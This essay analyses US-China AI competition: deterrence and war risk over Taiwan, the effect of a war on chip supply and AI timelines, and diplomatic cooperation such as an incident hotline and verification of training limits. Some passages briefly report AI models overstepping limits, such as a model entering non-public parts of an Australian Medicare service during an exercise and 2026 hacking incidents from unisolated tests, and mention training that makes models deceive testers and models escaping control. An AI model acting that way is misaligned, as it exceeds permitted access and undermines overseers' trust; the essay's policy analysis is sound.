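Mazarr thinks MAIM would create the opposite incentives to those of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction was fairly stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither had much to gain from one. Under MAIM, each side must always be ready to attack first. Each also has a reason to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack altogether. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

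This looks like the weakest of the three conditions. Better intelligence could make progress easier to see, and modest sabotage might close a short lead. But neither government controls how the other will react to an attack, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

### How likely is an attack?

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works in this sense.

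The same numbers also imply about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is not far below the chance of success. That would not necessarily mean war, since the action might be a cyberattack and the United States might simply carry on. These are one person's estimates about an event with no precedent. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

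In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Even if that is true, a country has many ways to respond without attacking. China could invest more in its own AI, steal American models, restrict rare earth exports or offer a deal, and it has already done some of these.

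Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. He wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to invest in intelligence, defences and backup systems so that a sudden attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, and say their strategy is not a way to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's advice to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities cannot be combined with MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues need those facilities to stay visible and vulnerable.

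Mazarr's case assumes that progress will be gradual and uneven, and that neither country will suddenly pull decisively ahead. Like other sceptics of a decisive lead, he expects many of AI's practical benefits to take years. The acceleration that Amodei described in September is a reason to be less confident about that timing, though it does not prove that a sudden leap is coming. Mazarr admits that a single clear threshold could change how both governments behave.

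Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centers. Both are far easier to observe than a model's abilities. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and agree to do so while many people still doubted the danger.

### War through miscalculation

A race could also lead to a war that neither government planned. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. Rendall and colleagues combine several of these dangers, and their argument is more convincing than the argument for any single route to war.

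The difficulty of measuring AI could make armed conflict more likely. A government can count a rival's ships and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise, and the best systems may be secret. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already got into its military systems.

Fear of a surprise attack could make this worse. A government could become more nervous even if it were not sure that AI could find its submarines or stop its missiles. In a crisis, even an unjustified fear of losing its nuclear weapons could lead it to act quickly.

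Militaries that compete over AI may also hand more decisions to machines, which would give people less time to correct a mistake. A weaker nuclear power might be the most tempted to automate, because it has the most reason to fear losing its weapons before it can use them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to help launch a nuclear response if its leaders were dead, is a precedent. Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen is a little reassuring on this point.

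AI might also prevent some wars. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it could help to monitor arms agreements, give leaders better information and make fewer errors from anger or fear. These benefits would be easier to get if the two countries were not racing, because their governments would have more time to check whether an AI's advice is good.

A war could begin over something unrelated to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats armed conflict as an indirect effect of an AI race, in which competition raises tensions until almost any incident can set off fighting. Making AI models safer would do little to prevent this, since a collision between ships near Taiwan would be just as dangerous if both countries' AI were perfectly aligned.

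## What would armed conflict do to AI development and its safety?

A war over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips, which would slow AI development everywhere. It would also give the US and Chinese governments reasons to hurry, keep secrets and take risks that they would refuse in peacetime. The slowdown could give researchers more time to make AI safe, but the governments' haste could leave them with less time than they would have had without a war.

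In an October 2022 comment on *US restricts GPU sales to China*, Gwern wrote that any attempt to invade Taiwan would be "tantamount to the destruction of TSMC", because missiles would hit the company's factories on the island's exposed western side. He thought this would set back the growth of AI models by "years, possibly decades". Chip factories are very expensive and rely on suppliers all over the world, and much of the knowledge needed to run them is in their engineers' heads. Investors would also want higher returns before paying for new factories.

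Other guesses vary just as widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post that describes its own analysis as mostly speculation, cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC and a prediction that the world's microprocessor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. These estimates measure different things, since a company might learn to make chips as good as TSMC's long before it could make as many.

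### The chips that already exist

American and Chinese data centers would keep their existing chips in a war unless the data centers were bombed. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined processing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That stock had tripled in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued through 2026, the stock is now around 40 million H100-equivalents, with more than half of it less than a year old.

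On the same trend, the stock would reach about 100 million by the end of 2027. If deliveries stopped now, it would stay at 40 million or shrink slightly as chips failed. AI companies that had planned their next models around the new chips would notice the shortage within months.

The leading AI companies would have some room to grow even then, because they hold less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A government could transfer chips to them from advertising, shopping and other commercial uses. Doubling the compute of a company like OpenAI this way would replace only about six months of growth, since its compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, and it would work only once or twice.

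### Production outside Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which do calculations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If a war stopped that production, not all of the other 38% would be available for AI, because an AI chip needs more than a processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists three bottlenecks: advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips), high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins processors and memory into one unit. Losing any one of them stops AI chip production.

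TSMC's site in Arizona is the main American backup if Taiwan's chip supply is lost. TSMC announced the site in 2020, and the first factory was still increasing its output in July 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start arriving at the second factory in late 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026. The site should eventually have 12 factories, at least two of them for packaging, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

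Arizona now makes about 30,000 wafers a month, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced ones. The industry analyst Handel Jones gave these estimates to the New York Times, as reported by the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). Jones said Arizona helps but cannot greatly change the situation. Its technology is about two generations behind Taiwan's, partly because Taiwanese rules require TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least one generation behind. Replacing Taiwan's output would take eight to ten more sites of Arizona's present size. The first took more than five years, with TSMC's Taiwanese engineers available to help.

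But AI needs only a small part of that output, since phones and ordinary computers use advanced wafers too. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. If 40 of them worked and every Arizona wafer went to AI, the site could produce about 14 million a year, nearly as many as the entire stock of January 2026. Arizona's process is two generations behind, but it is similar to the one used for the H100. Packaging is a harder problem, because Arizona's chips still have to go back to Taiwan for it. Until packaging plants open elsewhere, a blockade of Taiwan could leave American factories unable to finish their AI processors. Memory supplies would also be in doubt, since most memory comes from South Korea, which is close to the fighting.

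A blockade could do less lasting damage than an invasion. If it ended after six months with the factories intact and the engineers still there, production could recover fairly quickly. Replacing destroyed factories would take years, although Gwern's estimate of "decades" now looks too pessimistic for AI chips.

### From fewer chips to slower AI

AI also improves through better algorithms, but researchers need chips to find them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. It measures an AI by its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate.

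In Whitfill and colleagues' model, more compute lengthens the time horizon by allowing both more training and more of the experiments that produce better algorithms. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Tests on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were broadly consistent with the training effect. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although they do not consider the evidence decisive.

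The model can also give a rough idea of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. If a fixed stock of chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year, efficiency would rise from 1 to about 2.25 after a year without new chips and 3.5 after two. Two years of war would then bring the algorithmic progress of one normal year, with none of the usual gains from larger training runs.

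This calculation could overstate the delay. The model assumes that a lack of chips limits experiments and a lack of researchers never does, which rules out AI speeding up its own development by taking over the research. Amodei thinks something like this has been happening since the summer of 2026. And if most recent Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan wrote, the existing stock of chips could in principle train more than a thousand such models at once. On balance, destroying TSMC's Taiwanese factories would probably delay advanced AI by one to several years, and a short blockade would delay it by much less.

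### Who would lose more?

A war would cut off more new chips to the United States than to China, but the United States would start with far more existing chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China also depends on chip supplies that it would lose in a war. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Washington would stop legal sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy.

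China would have an advantage in a war if its chip factories kept working, as they might. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so its output would matter only if Nvidia's fell almost to zero. That could happen for a year or two if the United States had no way to package its chips. The American lead would probably survive the start of a war, then depend on whether Arizona's chip production or Huawei's grew faster.

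A settlement could change this. The forum post on Taiwan war timelines suggests that China might use a blockade to bargain for access to TSMC's chips or for looser export controls. An American government that did not expect AGI soon might consider this a small concession for peace.

### What governments accept in wartime

The usual example of wartime risk-taking is the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion could start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The bomb's scientists showed that the disaster was very improbable, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the Trinity test of July 1945.

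The Manhattan Project went ahead while some of its own scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Project scientists checked the danger and correctly concluded that it would not. It is much harder to check whether an AI more capable than its developers will keep pursuing their aims, so a wartime government could take the same care with AI and get a much less reliable answer.

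The timing of the Trinity test is more worrying. The Americans had begun the project out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had never come close and had surrendered two months before the test. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". In 1945, the project continued partly because it was already under way and partly because the war with Japan gave the government another reason to finish it. An AI project begun out of fear of China might likewise continue after that fear proved mistaken.

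The Soviet biological weapons programme is a case of military rivalry in peacetime. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Researchers have confirmed at least 66 deaths, though Emery-Xu and colleagues put the number at over 100. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Soviet biologists later said that fear of the Americans catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety.

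The 1979 Sverdlovsk leak is good evidence that secrecy makes an accident harder to learn from. Doctors treated patients without knowing what had happened, and laboratories in other countries could not correct the same mistake. The case is weaker evidence that rivalry caused the leak, because laboratories also have accidents without a military rival. For example, genetic evidence suggests that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 came from a research laboratory. Because the Sverdlovsk leak happened in peacetime, it is not evidence of how much fighting would add to the danger.

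AI companies might become similarly secretive in a war. OpenAI was able to publish a report on the Hugging Face incident and let METR investigate because the incident was embarrassing but not a military secret. If the same agents had been working for the Pentagon, the government might have classified everything about them. Other companies would then have had less warning of a fault their own agents might share.

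How much governments rush AI development depends on what they believe about AI. The forum post predicts that if leaders began to take AGI seriously during a war, they would start secret Manhattan Projects, attack chip factories and data centers, and leave little room for safety research. But it also argues that a war over Taiwan could come years before either government expects AGI. Such a war would still cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips, but most military demand for AI might be for drones, translation and intelligence analysis, which would involve much less of the haste that matters for existential risk.

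### War as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord calls great-power war an existential risk factor, meaning that it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could be one itself. Such a war could lead the powers involved to build new weapons, take risks with new technology and stop working together on shared dangers.

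To estimate how much great-power war matters, Ord asks how much existential risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight each other this century. He guesses about a tenth. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so great-power war contributes more than one percentage point, which is more than most of the individual dangers in his book. This figure already accounts for the chance that no such war happens. If the chance of war were one in three, for example, a war would have to add about five percentage points of risk.

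These are the judgements of one philosopher, Ord, who made them before ChatGPT existed. The idea of a risk factor is more useful here than the number, because it makes clear that a war could increase the danger from AI even if the fighting ended long before anyone built AGI.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how the delay and the haste combine. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10% without a war, which is also Ord's estimate for this century. The delay caused by lost chips cuts that risk by 30%, to 7%. Haste then raises it by 50%, to 10.5%. The war also has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, for instance through nuclear weapons. AI can cause one only in the other 95% of cases, so the total is 5% + 0.95 × 10.5%, or about 15%.

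With no extra haste and a direct risk of only 1%, the total risk is about 8%, lower than without the war. The table shows all four combinations.

| | Direct risk of 5% | Direct risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Haste raises AI risk by 50% | 15% | 11% |
| No extra haste | 12% | 8% |

Changing only one of the two assumptions leaves the total above 10%. If the direct risk is more than about 3%, this delay cannot offset it, even without any haste. If the direct risk is 1%, the war lowers the total only if haste raises AI risk by less than 30%.

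Ord's other estimates support the lower direct risk. He gives nuclear war about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10%, then each such war would have a 1% chance of causing one, and a war over Taiwan might not go nuclear. The answer then depends mostly on how much a war would rush AI development, and so on whether the two governments think AI will decide the war's outcome.

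A war that killed ten million people without threatening humanity's survival would not change these totals, so the 8% is not an argument for fighting one. The totals also leave out other risks that war might raise, such as a renewed biological weapons programme.

### Would researchers use the extra time for safety?

The assumed 30% cut in AI risk is probably too large if a war would also disrupt safety research. No country with an advanced AI industry has yet fought a great-power war, so there is little direct evidence on whether it would.

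A war between the United States and China would threaten funding for AI development and safety research. Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, according to Insurance Journal, and that stock markets with many AI companies could collapse. AI companies pay for much of the world's AI safety research, and donors whose wealth is in technology shares pay for a good part of the rest. In the milder case of the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the growth of AI compute, but could slow data center construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf. A war over Taiwan would disrupt the supply of AI chips as well as funding.

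Safety researchers also need chips, and they would have to compete with the armed forces for them. Even in peacetime, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restricting how the military could use Claude. In a war, the Pentagon would have stronger legal powers to direct companies and less patience with objections. It would probably still pay for some safety work, since commanders do not want weapons that ignore orders or models that China can steal. But it would mostly test whether a system does its present job reliably. Research on whether a much more capable system might escape control would be easier to postpone.

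A war would also separate people who now work together. Many researchers at American AI companies come from China, and the US government might exclude them from secret projects. Chinese and American scientists would find it harder to compare results or warn each other about a dangerous fault.

Some useful work would continue, because today's models would still run and researchers could study them for longer before more powerful ones replaced them. A chip shortage would slow AI development more than Anthropic's six-week training delay did, because it would also limit the experiments needed to develop the next model.

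However, some of the extra time might disappear once chip production recovered. Developers would have learned during the shortage to get more out of each chip, and could then apply those methods to a rapidly growing supply, so AI might improve faster than it had before the war. Researchers would have gained time with today's models but could lose some time with the more powerful models that followed, which is when Amodei thinks extra time is most valuable.

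## Can hostile states still cooperate on AI safety?

In 2022, a sceptical reader on LessWrong asked how advocates of limiting compute for safety would convince China that the limits were not a ploy to cripple it. The question is hard because a US government that feared dangerous AI and one that only wanted to win would both have reasons to keep chips from China. Chinese officials can therefore learn very little about American motives from the chip controls alone.

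Chinese officials could learn more about Washington's motives from a step that a government bent on winning would avoid. As a hypothetical example, suppose they think there is a 20% chance that Washington sincerely wants AI to be safe. Suppose also that a sincere government would cap its own companies' training runs half the time, and an insincere one 5% of the time. If Washington imposed a cap, they should raise their estimate to about 71% (0.10 out of 0.14). The actual US controls include no such step. They restrict China and leave American companies free to train whatever they like.

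Other countries share the suspicion. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this partly as a reference to the American chip controls.

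Governments can cooperate on some things without trusting each other's motives. Two hostile governments may both want to avoid an accidental war, for example. Most of what the United States and China have agreed to on AI reflects a shared interest of this kind.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to depart visibly from Russia's position to agree. Earlier that year, diplomats and experts from both countries had met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI risks, but the talks produced no significant results.

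The statement did not require either country to change a weapon or let anyone inspect one. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, values it for showing that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing. But they took a year to agree on a sentence that hardly anyone would oppose, which is slow when AI companies release new models every few months.

The Trump administration took up AI with China in 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the May summit in Beijing with moving the subject into a more pragmatic framework. In September, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI. It took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so "first" presumably excludes the earlier talks in Geneva. It helps that officials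 in those consultations already meet often. But either government could start trading safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

After Xi's state visit, both governments published lists of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House listed the same two items but called the technology "super intelligence", a term absent from the Chinese list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

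The accounts differ more on what the presidents said. According to China's foreign ministry, Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a few hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that China agreed. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries not to "guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about the chip controls. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

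The Shenzhen talks of 19 November produced less in writing. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. It includes no reply from Trump on the subject. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

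The most specific claim came from Treasury Secretary Bessent on television the next day, and AsiaOne quotes two versions of it. In one, humans take part in any military decision that AI makes, while in the other, AI must not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no agreement on military AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

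| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Written | Written |
| Regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Written | Written |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Written | Written |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | Written | Not in Xinhua's list |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Spoken, by Trump | Not in Xinhua's account |
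| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Spoken, by Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account |

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new limits on rented chips. Xi was therefore discussing shared dangers with a government that was tightening the controls he wanted it to loosen. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

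### A hotline for AI accidents

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements, and commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviets that American planes were heading to the area to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

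Hostile governments had reason to maintain the hotline because a false alarm could have killed millions of people on both sides. AI could cause similar misunderstandings. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model got into a Chinese military network in the same way, Chinese officials would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt American warning would give them an explanation to check before retaliating, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

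So far the channel lacks most of what it would need. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, and public accounts do not make clear whether they held a separate session.

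An AI channel meant for crises also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

An AI channel could create a problem that the nuclear hotline did not have, because a government could carry out a deliberate cyberattack and then use the channel to blame an escaped model. Records of what the model did would make this excuse harder to use, but they might also reveal how the model works. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on what evidence should accompany an alert.

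### Sharing locks with an enemy

During the Cold War, the United States also helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer. American engineers had developed permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, American officials deliberately made the idea known to the Soviets. Locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too, by preventing a rogue officer from firing one.

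In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when states succeed in helping rivals with nuclear safety and security. He compares four cases in which the United States considered sharing such technology: with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around the turn of the century, and Russia from the mid-1990s. He argues that success depends on how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple safeguard by describing the general idea and letting its rival's engineers develop it. Sharing a complex one requires experts to pass on detailed practical knowledge, some of it close to weapons secrets, so they need to have built trust by working together.

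The early locks were simple enough to share with the Soviet Union even when relations were very hostile. By the 1990s the technology was more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists had built close working relationships, and sharing went ahead. American and Chinese laboratories had begun similar contacts, but accusations of Chinese spying ended them in the late 1990s. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

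Four cases are too few to be conclusive, especially when the same country was the potential helper in all of them, but Ding's distinction is useful for AI. The United States could tell China that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their testers, and Chinese researchers could test this on their own models. Helping them fix the fault in a particular model might require access to its weights and training methods, which no company would currently give a rival. Restrictions on visits and joint research could do lasting damage because complex safeguards depend on personal trust.

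The comparison also has a weakness, because some AI safety methods make a product much better, while a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the explosion larger. Developers first used human ratings of a model's answers to make it follow people's intentions, and the method helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An American official could reasonably worry that sharing the next such method would help Chinese companies catch up.

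### Which safety work can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that ways of verifying what AI developers are doing and shared protocols for handling AI safely may be suitable areas for cooperation.

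A protocol might specify how to isolate a model during a dangerous test, or when to stop a training run. Companies could agree on one without showing each other their models. The hacking incidents of 2026 happened partly because developers failed to separate tests from the real internet, so a common standard for isolating tests could prevent accidents without making anyone's AI more capable.

It is harder for rival states to cooperate on testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a good test needs detailed questions about which steps are difficult, and those questions would be useful to a weapons programme. Two governments could each write their own questions but agree on which dangers to test for and how to report the results. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, though he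 warns that distrust could hinder even these.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues* (2025), Siddiqui and other colleagues, including Ding, analysed more than 40 AI policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the need to involve many groups in governance. These are good subjects for a first meeting, but a government can favour reliable AI in a document without being willing to give anything up for it. The overlap is also weak evidence of whether the two countries would agree on how to handle a model that might escape control.

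Chinese policy has since moved closer to that subject. A safety framework Beijing released in September 2026 explicitly covers loss of control. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a published safety report. Soon afterwards, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for severe risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.

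These reports are a form of cooperation that needs no agreement between governments. Researchers in each country can read about a fault in the other's models and look for it in their own. Thorbecke expects the self-interest of companies and governments to achieve more than a summit accord would. This seems right for faults that hurt the developer's own customers. Self-interest is less promising for deciding how fast to build more powerful systems, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

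### Checking a limit on AI training

Agreeing to limit AI training would be much harder for the two governments than setting up an incident channel or exchanging research, because each would give up some progress and fear that the other was secretly continuing. Amodei told the Security Council that governments should start with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for checking each other's commitments.

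The history of arms control is a reason to take verification seriously. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded the programme that later caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

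Sullivan explains that AI is harder to check than missiles because satellites can count missiles but not algorithms, and nobody can tell from outside everything a model can do. The same model can help both a scientist and an army. Private companies do most of the AI work in the United States, so a promise by the government means little unless it can bind those companies.

Chips are relatively easy to count, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using them to verify compliance with rules on AI training. Chips would regularly save evidence of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would check that it accounted for the evidence saved on a sample of chips. To limit what inspectors learn, a developer could first hand over only digital fingerprints of its records, which are short codes that identify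 a file without revealing its contents. Inspectors could later choose a short stretch of training and have it repeated on computers that both sides trusted. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Random checks of chips can work well. If China has the equivalent of 4 million H100s, a tenth of the rough world total for late 2026, a training run of 10^26 operations on 30,000 of them would use 0.75% of its chips. Each random check would then have a 99.25% chance of missing the run, but the chance that 400 checks all miss it is 0.9925^400, or about 5%. The United States has perhaps 29 million, so inspectors there would need about 2,900 checks to get the same 5%. Two large governments could manage this many checks under an agreement.

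The calculation assumes that every chip is on the inspectors' list. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share still holds, China could have more than a million H100-equivalents that its own government might be unable to list, enough for about 40 such runs at once. The export controls, which some people support on safety grounds, have given Chinese companies a strong reason to hide their chips, which are what inspectors would most need to count.

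Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, a developer could get the same result a year later with fewer than 9,000 chips, and inspectors in China would need about 1,400 checks to find the training run. Governments would have to keep reopening the negotiation to lower the limit. A limit on training would also miss much of the danger if AI systems improved their successors through many small experiments, which is roughly what Amodei fears.

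Several parts of a system for inspecting AI training do not exist yet. Inspectors would need chips whose records a government could not falsify, even if it owned the data center and employed the engineers, and a facility that both governments trusted to repeat training runs. The two governments would also have to agree on who made the monitoring equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip contained a back door, much as Pakistani officials had once feared hidden switches in American locks for nuclear weapons. China would be unlikely to accept American monitoring chips unless its own engineers could examine them, and American officials would worry about what those engineers might learn.

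If governments followed the 1963 precedent, they would start with what they can already see. Satellites can spot the construction of very large data centers, so a limit on those would be easier to check than a limit on algorithms or research. American and Chinese engineers could work together on verification methods even before their governments decide whether they want a limit. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of two areas suitable for cooperation.

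### The case against talking

Many analysts expect little US-China cooperation on AI safety. Before the September summit, Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and predicted a working group, hotline or framework for future talks at best. His forecast was fairly accurate. Allison thinks the two governments mean different things by "risk" because Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party.

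Allison's colleagues in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) add that past commitments have not held up well. James Lewis expected Xi to seek concessions while giving up as little as possible, and complained that China had not really fulfilled any of its earlier promises. Elly Rostoum recalled a mid-2010s deal in which the two countries agreed to stop hacking each other, and thought that any force it once had was gone. China also suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so a quarrel about something else could easily interrupt talks on AI.

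China could exploit talks by asking for chips in return for attending, using technical meetings to learn American methods, or agreeing to a slowdown and continuing development in secret. American officials could exploit them too, for example by proposing safety rules that mainly hurt open-weight models, where Chinese companies are strongest. Talks might also lead voters to think somebody has dealt with the danger.

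How much a government could lose if the other side cheats depends on what it has agreed to. If the United States stopped advancing its models for six months because of a Chinese promise that turned out to be false, it could lose most or all of its lead. If China fails to report an incident through a new hotline, the United States is hardly worse off than it was without one. The risk of Chinese cheating is therefore a very strong objection to an unverified pause but quite a weak one to a hotline. That risk is also a reason to work on verification, since without it even two sincere governments could not safely agree to slow down.

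The two governments can share an interest in preventing some AI risks even if they define risk differently. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. The Communist Party has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls because it wants to stay in power. Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, sees common ground here and wants the United States to lead by example by forbidding its companies to automate their research completely. Such a ban would require a sacrifice from the United States, so Chinese officials could not easily dismiss it as a ploy, provided they could verify it.

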